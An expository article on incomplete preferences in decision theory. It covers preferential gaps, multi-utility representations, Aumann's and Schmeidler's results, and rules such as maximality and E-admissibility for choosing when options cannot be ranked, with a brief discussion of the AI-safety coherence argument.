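# Incomplete preferences: rationality, choice and games when some outcomes cannot be ranked

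## Preferences that leave some options unranked

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The agent may be a person, a committee or a machine, and the options may be goods, careers, policies or gambles. Standard decision theory and economics rule out such preferences with an axiom called completeness, under which any two options are either ranked or tied. Theorists have doubted this axiom since the 1940s. In the textbook model, a rational agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. This model fits only agents whose preferences are complete.

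### Four ways two options can stand

Formal work usually starts from a single relation, weak preference, and derives the others from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when A is at least as preferred as B. It strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and the two are incomparable for it.

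| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strict preference for A |
| fails | holds | strict preference for B |
| holds | holds | indifference |
| fails | fails | preferential gap |

Completeness is the assumption that no pair of options ever falls in the last row of this table. This assumption does not follow from the definitions, whereas the definition of strict preference does rule out strictly preferring both A to B and B to A. People also do not always need complete preferences to make ordinary choices. Someone who must take one of five objects, and knows she prefers one to all the rest, has no reason to compare the other four.

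One can guarantee completeness by changing the relation. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recalls that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a founding text of modern decision theory, found indifference and incompleteness hard to tell apart and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". Since nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other, this relation always holds in at least one direction. But it treats ties and gaps in the ranking alike, and transitivity then fails.

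### The sweetening test

A tie differs from a gap in how it responds to small changes. An agent who cares only about money has no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If either pot gains a dollar, the agent strictly prefers that pot, and if either loses a dollar, the agent strictly prefers the other. Any such change, however small, breaks the tie. Decision theorists call the improvement a sweetening and the worsening a souring.

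The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and the return of a long-lost wedding album (B). Suppose the agent has no strict preference here either. Sweetening the egg with a dollar bill gives A+. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, but it may still have no strict preference between A+ and the album. If so, it was not indifferent between the egg and the album. Unlike a tie, which any sweetening would break, a gap survives some sweetenings, though not necessarily all of them. The agent might well prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album.

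An agent who strictly prefers A+ to A, but does not rank B against either, has the smallest pattern of preferences in which a gap behaves differently from a tie. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, build this difference into their definitions. They take strict preference as basic and count an agent as indifferent between two options only if exactly the same things are strictly better than each. A and B are therefore not tied, because A+ is strictly better than A but not strictly better than B.

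People can pick arbitrarily between options they cannot rank, so the fact that "people, in the end, make choices", an old defence of completeness, does not show that their preferences are complete. On the view behind this defence, someone offered the egg or the album prefers the egg if she always takes it, and is indifferent if she tosses a coin. But a single coin toss looks the same whether she is indifferent or cannot rank the two. The difference shows only over several choices. If she picks arbitrarily between A and B, and between A+ and B, but never takes A when A+ is on offer, she is not choosing as an indifferent person would.

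A disagreement about what a preference is underlies this defence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts psychological preference, a state of mind naturally taken to be incomplete, with revealed preference, which economists infer from choices and which is not. The method of collecting data can also make preferences look complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply the comparisons used to align AI systems must generally name one of two answers as the better. The resulting data therefore show a ranking even where the person had none.

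Giving unranked options the same number does not work either. Let u be a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. If "no preference" means equal utility, then u(A+) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A), so u(A+) = u(A). But the agent strictly prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A). *Why Not Subagents?* makes this argument with pizzas (pepperoni is preferred to mushroom, and anchovy is unranked against both) and calls the pattern strong incompleteness. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function can still represent the agent's preferences. Unequal numbers also fail for the egg and the album. Scoring A+ at 3, B at 2 and A at 1 captures the agent's preference for A+ over A but adds preferences for A+ over B and B over A, which the agent lacks. The usual remedy is to use a set of utility functions instead of one.

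The same three options show that Savage's relation, "is not preferred to", is not transitive here. A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, but A+ is preferred to A.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Aumann's doubt

Completeness owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its options are lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities; a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The theorem rests on four axioms:

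- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it keeps that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers an even chance of tea or juice to an even chance of coffee or juice.
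- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z with a high enough chance of X is better than Y, and some gamble with a low enough chance of X is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so an agent that leaves even one pair of lotteries unranked has no such utility function.

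Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two alternatives, as completeness requires. They remarked that a theory without this assumption would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2002) quote both remarks in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the best-known statement of the doubt about completeness. He thought that real people violate all the axioms, but that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" because it is hard to accept even as a standard people ought to meet. Some comparisons involve far-fetched situations that a person will never face, and she may feel unable to judge them honestly. Others are too complex for intuition. And some preferences are only roughly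 defined. A person might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, reverse the preference when the odds are reversed, and decline to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Completeness requires her to rank the two options at every set of odds in between. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force such decisions, and it is hard to see what mistake she makes by declining. Opinion has since moved some way towards his view. *Choices without preferences*, a recent psychology paper, describes the axiom as "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible".

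### Where gaps come from

The most discussed source of unranked options is a conflict between values that have no common measure. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career would still not clearly beat the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that many such examples set one kind of value against another, though a plurality of values does not by itself make the options incomparable. Karni and Vierø give a medical case in which one treatment offers 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and another offers 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient may see no reason to rank the treatments that way.

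Unsettled beliefs can also leave options unranked, even for someone whose tastes are definite. Suppose a person can say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 30 and 50 percent. She then cannot rank a bet that pays $100 if it rains against a lottery that pays $100 with a known probability of 40 percent. Karni and Vierø measure this incompleteness by the width of the range of known probabilities at which the person prefers neither the lottery nor the bet, here 20 percentage points. They measure incompleteness of taste similarly, by the range of sure sums that a person can rank neither above nor below a given lottery. When both kinds are present, they generally interact, because the person is unsure both which lottery the bet resembles and what that lottery is worth.

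Groups are a third source of incomplete preferences. A family whose members disagree about two holidays may have no preference as a family, even though each member has one. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) recommends treating the preferences of families and committees as incomplete for this reason. Economists already do something similar when they use Pareto dominance, which ranks one state of affairs above another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Dubra and colleagues observe that the most common welfare ordering in economics is therefore incomplete.

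### Real gaps and apparent ones

Some preferences look incomplete only because an observer does not know all of them. Researchers who study voting, for example, often have only partial ballots, so they treat the voters' preferences as incomplete. A person can also be unaware of some of her own preferences. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. Reflection or information would resolve the first kind in exactly one way, because the person had a full ranking all along. The second kind could be resolved in several ways, and the third cannot be resolved at all. The choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda may be of the third kind.

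Vagueness is harder to set aside. "Better than", like "bald", may have borderline cases. If so, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one, whereas a strict gap requires it to be false that either is better and false that they are equally good. The philosopher John Broome has argued that vagueness explains all the supposed cases of incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle about comparatives to which others have produced many counterexamples. Ruth Chang holds that such options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Espinoza (2008) concludes in *The small improvement argument* that we cannot use sweetening cases to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. That seems right, because a borderline case of "better" would also remain borderline if a dollar were added to one option.

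A more basic limit is that the test depends on assumptions about transitivity, which van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly in *Small amendment arguments*. Suppose that the agent strictly prefers A+ to A and has no strict preference between B and either of them. If A and B were tied, then A+ would be better than something tied with B, and so better than B, which contradicts the supposition. The step from "better than a tied option" to "better" is a weak form of transitivity, and the argument fails without it. Souring needs the mirror-image condition. A version in which the change is neutral needs indifference itself to be transitive. Their example is a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts, has no strict preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, and strictly prefers the second concert to the opera. If the first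 concert and the opera were tied, the second concert would also be tied with the opera, which contradicts that strict preference.

The weaker conclusion that there is a gap somewhere among the three options needs only Suzumura consistency, the condition that if a chain of weak preferences runs from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. This condition does not determine which two options the gap is between, since the agent might be indifferent between the egg and the album and have a gap between the album and the sweetened egg.

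An observer who knows only the agent's strict preferences cannot infer a gap, because the agent might have complete but non-transitive preferences that tie B with both A and A+. Van Hees and colleagues add that choice is possible on either reading. If the preferences are complete, some option is still at least as preferred as every other. If they are incomplete, Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference, which also rules out the classic way of exploiting an agent. They conclude that if the pattern is a problem for rational choice at all, it is a problem for the agent with complete preferences, since that agent has such a cycle, with A+ preferred to A, A tied with B, and B tied with A+.

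Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, makes the same logical point as an objection. The judgments about A+, A and B are jointly inconsistent with completeness and transitivity, so one can keep transitivity and conclude that there is a gap, or keep completeness and conclude that transitivity fails. One can also deny that a fully rational agent would make those judgments, as Donald Regan did. He held that such a person should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, and most work on incomplete preferences assumes transitivity. Anyone who assumes it and accepts the judgments about the egg and the album must also accept a gap.

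### The coherence argument

Whether an agent can have gaps in its preferences is a separate question from whether those gaps would leave it worse off. The coherence argument, which is common in writing on AI safety, connects the two. It uses the idea of a dominated plan, which is a plan the agent follows when it could have followed another whose outcome it strictly prefers.

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated plans.
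2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated plans.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to a numerical representation. It contains nothing about plans or losses, so it does not establish the first premise. Showing that a gap in preferences leads to a loss requires a further argument, usually a money pump, in which a series of offers known in advance leads the agent to a dominated outcome. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, denies that violating completeness must leave an agent worse off, since the agent can keep what it has unless an offer is unambiguously better. In the egg and album example, the dispute is over whether an agent that could have had A+ might trade it for B and then B for A, and whether anything in its preferences would make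 it do so.

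## Describing incomplete preferences with sets of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent an agent that cannot rank the album against the egg or the sweetened egg, though no single function can. Each function ranks all the options, and the agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much utility as the second. Economists call such a set a multi-utility representation. One always exists for a finite list of sure outcomes, but for lotteries its existence depends on which axioms the agent's preferences satisfy.

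### Sure outcomes and the committee with vetoes

In the example, the agent's only strict preference is for A+ (the egg with a dollar) over A (the egg), and it ranks B (the album) against neither. Two complete rankings have exactly this much in common:

- A+ above A above B
- B above A+ above A

The same method works for every partial order on finitely many options. If the agent does not rank X and Y, we can place X above Y and add any further rankings that transitivity requires. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require the agent to already prefer Y to X. Repeating the step for the remaining unranked pairs produces a completion, which is a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has. Starting with Y above X produces a different completion. Every completion therefore preserves the agent's preferences, while any two options the agent leaves unranked appear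 in one order in some completions and in the opposite order in others.

A few utility functions are usually enough to represent incomplete preferences. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings needed so that one option is above another in the partial order exactly when every ranking puts it above. The egg and album example has order dimension 2. For four or more options, the dimension is at most half the number of options, and often far smaller. Suppose a diner likes each of ten toppings and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. There are 1,024 possible pizzas, but ten rankings are enough, each giving priority to a different topping.

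The rankings are like members of a committee that swaps what it holds only if no member objects. If the committee holds the album, the member who ranks the album first blocks any swap for the egg. If it holds the egg, the other member blocks a swap for the album. Both approve a swap of A for A+. The committee therefore keeps what it has whenever it faces an unranked alternative, which is only one of several possible rules for choosing with incomplete preferences. A market whose traders refuse any deal that leaves them worse off behaves similarly, because it will not move from one distribution of wealth to another if some trader would lose.

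The committee describes the agent's preferences and need not match anything inside the agent. Every finite partial order has such a representation, so gaps in an agent's preferences are not evidence that it contains separate parts with their own goals. If there were such parts, they might also bargain with one another, and *Why Not Subagents?* uses that possibility to argue against lasting gaps.

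### Why lotteries need numbers

Rankings of sure outcomes do not settle how an agent compares gambles. For that, the members of the committee need utilities:

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under both functions. An even lottery between A+ and B is worth 1 under u1, the same as A, and 1.5 under u2, where A is worth 0. The agent therefore strictly prefers this lottery to A, although it cannot rank B alone against A. An even lottery between A and B is worth 0.5 under u1, less than A, and 1 under u2, more than A, so the agent has a preferential gap between that lottery and A.

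These results depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Under u1, the difference between A+ and A equals the difference between A and B, so a half chance of the improvement just makes up for a half chance of the album. If u1 assigned A+ only 1.01, the three sure outcomes would keep the same ranking, but the agent would prefer a lottery between A+ and B over a sure A only if the chance of A+ were at least about 99 percent.

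### Aumann's one-way utility

In 1962, Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions it must meet. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, the function must give p the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, it must give them the same. The converse need not hold, so one cannot infer a preference from a higher number. The sum of u1 and u2 is a one-way utility of this kind. It scores A+ at 3, B at 2 and A at 1, the same scoring that failed earlier as a full description.

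An agent that maximizes such a function never takes a lottery when it strictly prefers another available one. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) describes this as the main merit of Aumann's approach. But the function does not show which options the agent is unable to rank, or what else it might reasonably have chosen. Also, not every member of a multi-utility representation is a one-way utility. For example, u1 assigns A the same utility as the even lottery between A+ and B, although the agent strictly prefers the lottery.

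For finitely many outcomes, Aumann needed only transitivity, independence and a mild continuity condition. Under this condition, if every mixture of x and y that gives x some chance is strictly better than z, then z is not strictly better than y.

In 1964 Aumann reported that the paper's Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. These corrections did not affect the existence of a one-way utility. Evren credits the 1962 and 1964 papers together with a partial converse to the result that maximizing such a function is safe. If the available lotteries form a flat-sided set with finitely many corners, then each maximal lottery (one to which the agent strictly prefers no other available lottery) has the highest expected utility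 under some function that respects the agent's strict preferences. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* list a further corrigendum from 2019 that corrects "a minor error".

### The expected multi-utility theorem

A full description of the agent's preferences needs the whole set of functions. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells showed in 1998 when such a set exists for finitely many outcomes, and Dubra and colleagues extended the result to infinite sets of prizes that form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from $0 to $100. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give a compact statement of the finite case. Under the axioms below, and only under them, there is a set U of utility functions such that

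p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where each sum runs over all outcomes x. The axioms are:

- Reflexivity: the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself.
- Transitivity.
- Independence, as before, but for weak preference instead of strict preference.
- Continuity: weak preference survives limits. If the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach p and q, it weakly prefers p to q.

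These axioms replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom with reflexivity and use a slightly stronger version of continuity. If we add completeness back, a single utility function is enough.

The proof is geometric. A lottery over n outcomes is a list of n probabilities, so one can subtract one lottery from another.

1. By independence, whether the agent weakly prefers p to q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q, and not on its length or on where the two lotteries lie.
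2. Let K contain every positive multiple of p − q for each pair in which the agent weakly prefers p to q. Transitivity and independence make K a convex cone, which means that it contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when p − q lies in K.
3. Continuity makes K closed, so that it includes its own boundary.
4. Now take any pair in which the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. The difference p − q lies outside K, and the separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat surface through the origin with K on one side and p − q strictly on the other.
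5. The direction perpendicular to that surface is a list of n numbers, one for each outcome, and so it is a utility function. It respects every weak preference the agent has, but gives p a lower expected utility than q. Collecting one such function for every pair of this kind gives U.

In the egg and album example, K is a wedge with two edges, which correspond to u1 and u2. With four outcomes the cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone, and then no finite set of functions can represent the preferences. A finite set is always enough for preferences over a finite list of sure outcomes, because such a list has a finite order dimension.

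The set U is unique only up to changes that leave the preferences the same. One can multiply any function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include weighted sums and limits of functions already in U. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations expand them into the same closed set. For example, the function that scores A+, B and A at 3, 2 and 1 could join u1 and u2 without changing the preferences. So could a version of u1 with every number multiplied by ten, because the agent's preferences don't determine how much a gain under u1 counts against a loss under u2.

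The same mathematics describes real groups. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all have complete expected-utility preferences, and society weakly prefers whatever every individual weakly prefers, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. Danan and colleagues allow both individuals and society to have incomplete preferences. Given a technical condition, each of society's functions is then a weighted sum of functions, one drawn from each person's set. Society's preferences can be incomplete even when every individual's are complete, because its functions can use different weights. They can also be complete even when every individual's are incomplete. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) let coalitions have incomplete preferences and require that whatever two separate coalitions both prefer, their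 union prefers too. Comparisons of utility between different pairs of people must then be consistent with each other, much as exchange rates must be if nobody is to profit by trading in a circle.

### Schmeidler's theorem and the price of continuity

Two continuity conditions conflict when preferences are incomplete, though each seems harmless on its own. Under the closed condition, if the agent weakly prefers each of a series of options to x, and those options approach y, then it also weakly prefers y to x. Likewise, if it weakly prefers x to each of them, it weakly prefers x to y. Under the open condition, a strict preference still holds after any small enough change to either option. For complete preferences, each condition implies the other. But Schmeidler (1971) proved in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* that if the space of options is connected and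 the agent has at least one strict preference, the two conditions together force its preferences to be complete.

A space is connected if it is in one piece. A finite list of separate outcomes is not connected, so the theorem does not restrict preferences over it. The space of lotteries is connected, since one can move from any lottery to any other by shifting probability gradually.

The running example shows the conflict. Consider lotteries that yield A+ with probability t and B otherwise. The agent strictly prefers such a lottery to A when t is above 0.5 and has a gap when t is below 0.5. At t = 0.5, the open condition rules out a strict preference, because a slightly smaller t gives a gap. The closed condition requires a weak preference, because the agent has one at every larger t. If both conditions hold, the agent is therefore indifferent between A and the lottery with t = 0.5. But it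 strictly prefers the lottery with t = 0.6 to A, so it must also prefer that lottery to the one with t = 0.5. By independence, it must then prefer A+ to B, which it does not.

The general proof does not use probabilities or independence. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y, and take the set of all options that are strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. The set stays the same if "strictly" is replaced with "weakly", because an option tied with y is already strictly worse than x, and an option tied with x is already strictly better than y. The set is therefore both open and closed. In a connected space, the only nonempty set that is both open and closed is the whole space, so every option is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x.

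Now suppose that v and w are unranked and that v is strictly better than y. The same reasoning, applied to v and y, shows that w is strictly better than y or strictly worse than v. Since v and w are unranked, w is strictly better than y. The set of options strictly worse than both v and w is therefore nonempty, because it contains y. It is also the set of options weakly worse than both, because an option tied with v and weakly worse than w would make v weakly worse than w, and likewise with v and w swapped. As before, this set must be the whole space, so v is strictly worse than itself, which is impossible. If v is instead strictly worse than x, a mirror-image argument applies.

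Later work shows that the theorem's conclusion is hard to avoid by adjusting its assumptions. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) show that the connectedness it needs is a property of the preferences themselves, because it is enough to consider the notion of closeness that those preferences generate. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, impose continuity only on the probabilities used to mix options, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. They still derive completeness, without independence and with a weakened form of transitivity. They credit Juan Dubra with an earlier version that assumed independence and covered lotteries over finitely many prizes.

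Theorists who want to keep the gaps must therefore give up one of the two conditions. Dubra and colleagues keep the closed one, so the agent in the example strictly prefers the even lottery to A. Evren keeps the open one, so the agent strictly prefers p to q only if every function gives p a higher expected utility, and is indifferent only if every function gives them equal expected utility. The even lottery ties with A under u1 and beats it under u2, so the agent does not rank the two. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni instead define weak preference separately, so that strict preference is no longer just weak preference that holds in one direction. Both conditions can then hold, one for each relation.

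Evren's version is easier to work with because every function in U is a one-way utility and U can be compact, which here implies that it contains its own limits. Evren shows that, under the closed condition, no set can have both properties unless the agent's preferences are complete or the agent has no strict preferences. For example, the set of all weighted sums of u1 and u2 with both weights positive represents the same preferences as u1 and u2, and each sum is a one-way utility, but the set is not compact because it leaves out its limits u1 and u2.

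The open version has a normative drawback, which Evren acknowledges. An agent may decline to rank p above q even when some utility functions rank p higher and none ranks q higher. The closed version always ranks p above q in such cases, so it seems better as an account of how an agent ought to choose.

The multi-utility theorem also limits where gaps can occur. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) studies the largest sets of options within which an agent can rank every pair. If the agent's preferences have the representation of Dubra and colleagues, each of these sets is connected, and whenever the agent strictly prefers p to q, some lottery lies strictly between them. Sets of utility functions do not guarantee this for options other than lotteries. For example, if the options are the numbers from −1 to 1 and the functions are 1 − x² and x − x², the agent strictly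 prefers 1 to −1, but no option lies strictly between them.

### Infinitely many outcomes

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the hyperplane argument can fail. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, examine the problem in general mixture spaces, whose elements can be mixed in any proportion, as lotteries can. They use a stronger condition than Aumann's, called mixture continuity. It requires the agent to weakly prefer y to z if every mixture of x and y that gives x some chance is strictly better than z.

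Every preference relation with a multi-utility representation satisfies mixture continuity. The converse holds for preferences that satisfy independence if the space has finite or countably infinite dimension, as it does for lotteries over n outcomes, where the dimension is n − 1. But in every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both independence and mixture continuity and have no representation. This answers part of a question that Dubra and colleagues left open. With infinitely many prizes, their space of lotteries has uncountable dimension, so mixture continuity cannot replace their stronger condition.

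In such a space, the cone K can contain both endpoints of every line segment whose interior lies in K without being closed in the sense the separating hyperplane theorem requires. Then there are lotteries p and q such that the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, yet every utility function that respects its preferences gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Any set of these functions would therefore wrongly imply that the agent weakly prefers p to q.

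McCarthy and colleagues restore the theorem with an axiom they call countable domination. It requires a countable list of weakly preferred pairs such that the advantage in any other weakly preferred pair is at most a finite multiple of the advantage in some pair on the list. The axiom is sufficient but not necessary, and they know of no useful condition that is both. These difficulties do not arise for an agent that faces finitely many outcomes.

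### Unsettled beliefs

All the lotteries so far have had known probabilities, so the gaps in preference came from the agent's tastes. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs, using one utility function and a set of probability assignments. The agent strictly prefers one bet to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every probability assignment in the set. In the earlier example, where the chance of rain is between 30 and 50 percent, the agent strictly prefers the $100 bet on rain to a 25 percent chance of $100, and strictly prefers a 60 percent chance of $100 to the bet. Like Evren, Bewley kept the open condition. He combined this model with a rule that favours the status quo when options are unranked.

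Nau remarks in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) that the two models swap the roles of probabilities and utilities, and that a separating-hyperplane argument works for both. The models differ in what the agent can rank. An agent with unsettled beliefs and settled tastes can rank any two lotteries with known probabilities. An agent with settled beliefs and unsettled tastes may be unable to rank two sure outcomes, but can rank any two bets that pay either the same good prize or nothing. A limited form of completeness, added to independence and continuity, leaves only these two pure cases (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012).

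When both beliefs and tastes are unsettled, the natural representation is a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability assignment and a utility function. The philosopher Richard Bradley describes a person's state of mind in this way. Such sets are harder to handle because, as Nau points out, they are typically not convex: the average of two pairs need not be a pair. Suppose a top prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, and the agent's set contains two pairs:

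| | Chance of rain | Utility of a second prize |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Pair 2 | 80% | 0.2 |

Within each pair, the second prize is worth the same in any weather. We can average the two pairs' valuations of each prize in each state, where a valuation is a probability times a utility. When it rains, the second prize contributes 0.16 to expected utility and the top prize 0.5, so the second is worth 32 percent as much as the top prize. When it is dry, the second prize contributes 0.34 and the top prize 0.5, so the second is worth 68 percent as much. Because the second prize's value now depends on the weather, the average is not a probability assignment combined with one utility function.

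Nau solves this by first dropping the axiom that makes the value of a prize independent of the state of the world. Preferences then correspond to a set of probabilities paired with state-dependent utilities. This set is typically convex, so the hyperplane argument applies. Nau then adds the axiom back as a further constraint.

A list of the pairs also contains more information than separate lists of the beliefs and tastes. A bet that pays the second prize if it rains is worth 0.16 under both pairs, so the agent strictly prefers it to a 10 percent chance of the top prize. If the set instead contained every combination of the two beliefs and two tastes, one combination would have a 20 percent chance of rain and a utility of 0.2 for the second prize. The bet would be worth only 0.04 under that combination, so the agent could no longer rank it against the 10 percent chance of the top prize.

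## Choosing from a menu, and what the choices reveal

The rule "choose the best" works only if the menu contains an optimal option, meaning one that the agent weakly prefers to every other. A menu of the egg (A) and the album (B) has no optimal option for an agent that cannot rank them, so the rule permits neither. An agent has an optimal option in every finite menu only if its preferences are complete and its strict preferences never form a cycle. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore needs another rule, and an observer who wants to infer from its choices which options it cannot rank has to assume what that rule is.

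### Maximal options

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a rational chooser needs only to find a maximal option. On a menu of A and B, both are maximal. If A+ is added, only A+ and B are maximal. A finite menu always contains a maximal option as long as strict preferences do not run in a circle. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley (2015) proves that if preferences are transitive and a menu has any optimal options, those are its only maximal options, so Sen's rule gives the same result as "choose the best" on such menus.

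Two maximal options need not be equally good. Seamus Bradley compares choosing a maximal option to ordering as a vegetarian, who rejects every dish with meat but may still like some of the rest more than others. The rule can also be very permissive. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a penny whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is maximal because it pays a penny more if the coin never lands heads, but few people would call it a sensible choice. Bradley nevertheless finds a flaw in every stricter rule he examines, and he treats being maximal as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice.

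### Options that come first on some weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, called E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the agent's utility functions. Stewart (2015) explains in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* that when the agent's beliefs are also unsettled, the option must have the highest expected utility under at least one pairing of a probability assignment and a utility function from the agent's sets.

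To see how the two rules differ, suppose an agent scores options on two scales and prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well on both scales and better on one. It can choose X = (10, 0), Y = (0, 10) or Z = (4, 4). Z is maximal, because X does worse than Z on the second scale and Y does worse on the first. Now suppose the agent gives the first scale a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second a weight of 1 − w. X then scores 10w, Y scores 10(1 − w) and Z scores 4.

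| Weight on the first scale | X | Y | Z | Even lottery between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

At every weight, either X or Y scores at least 5, so Z never comes first and is not E-admissible. The even lottery between X and Y has an expected score of 5 on both scales, so the agent strictly prefers it to Z. If that lottery is on the menu, Z is no longer maximal either. Seamus Bradley notes that the two rules agree once the menu includes every lottery over its options, provided one first removes any option that is no better than another under any function and worse under some. So the choice between the rules matters little for an agent that can toss its own coin and values the toss as a lottery.

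E-admissibility also depends on which functions one counts as the agent's. If (6, 6) replaces Z, the new option comes first on neither scale, but it scores 6 on their equally weighted average, against 5 for X and Y. Adding the scales' weighted averages to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, yet the rule permits (6, 6) only if the averages are included. Levi resolves this for beliefs by requiring the set of probability assignments to contain all averages of its members.

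Comparing options in pairs does not identify the E-admissible ones either. Z beats X when w is below 0.4 and beats Y when w is above 0.6, so the rule permits Z in either pair. It does not permit Z when all three options are available, because no value of w makes Z better than both X and Y. Stewart gives a version with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, some yellow and some blue in unknown proportion. One bet pays $3 on red or blue, another pays $3 on red or yellow, and a third pays $1.50 whichever ball is drawn. The sure $1.50 is worth more than the first bet if fewer than 15 balls are blue, and more than the second if fewer than 15 are yellow, but both cannot be true because the yellow and blue balls total 60.

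Seamus Bradley regards this dependence on the menu as a flaw. He holds that if steak is acceptable when the only alternative is fish, and also when the only alternative is chicken, it should be acceptable when all three are available. Stewart treats the same behaviour as a reason to start from what the agent's beliefs and values permit rather than from preferences between pairs. The urn example supports Stewart's view. Whatever the mix of yellow and blue, one of the $3 bets has an expected value of at least $2. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth exactly $2, so someone who takes $1.50 in a three-way choice is passing up an option with a higher expected value.

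One could instead choose the option whose worst score is highest. That rule picks Z, whose worst score is 4, over X and Y, whose worst scores are 0. But it does not suit unsettled tastes, because adding a constant to a utility function can change the rule's pick without changing the preferences the function represents. If we add 10 to every score on the second scale, the worst scores of X, Y and Z become 10, 0 and 4, and the rule picks X. This problem does not arise when beliefs are unsettled but there is a single utility function. Seamus Bradley shows that even then the rule can permit a bad bet. It treats a bet that pays £1 on ten heads in a row as no worse than one that pays £1 on a single head, since both are worth nothing if the coin never lands heads.

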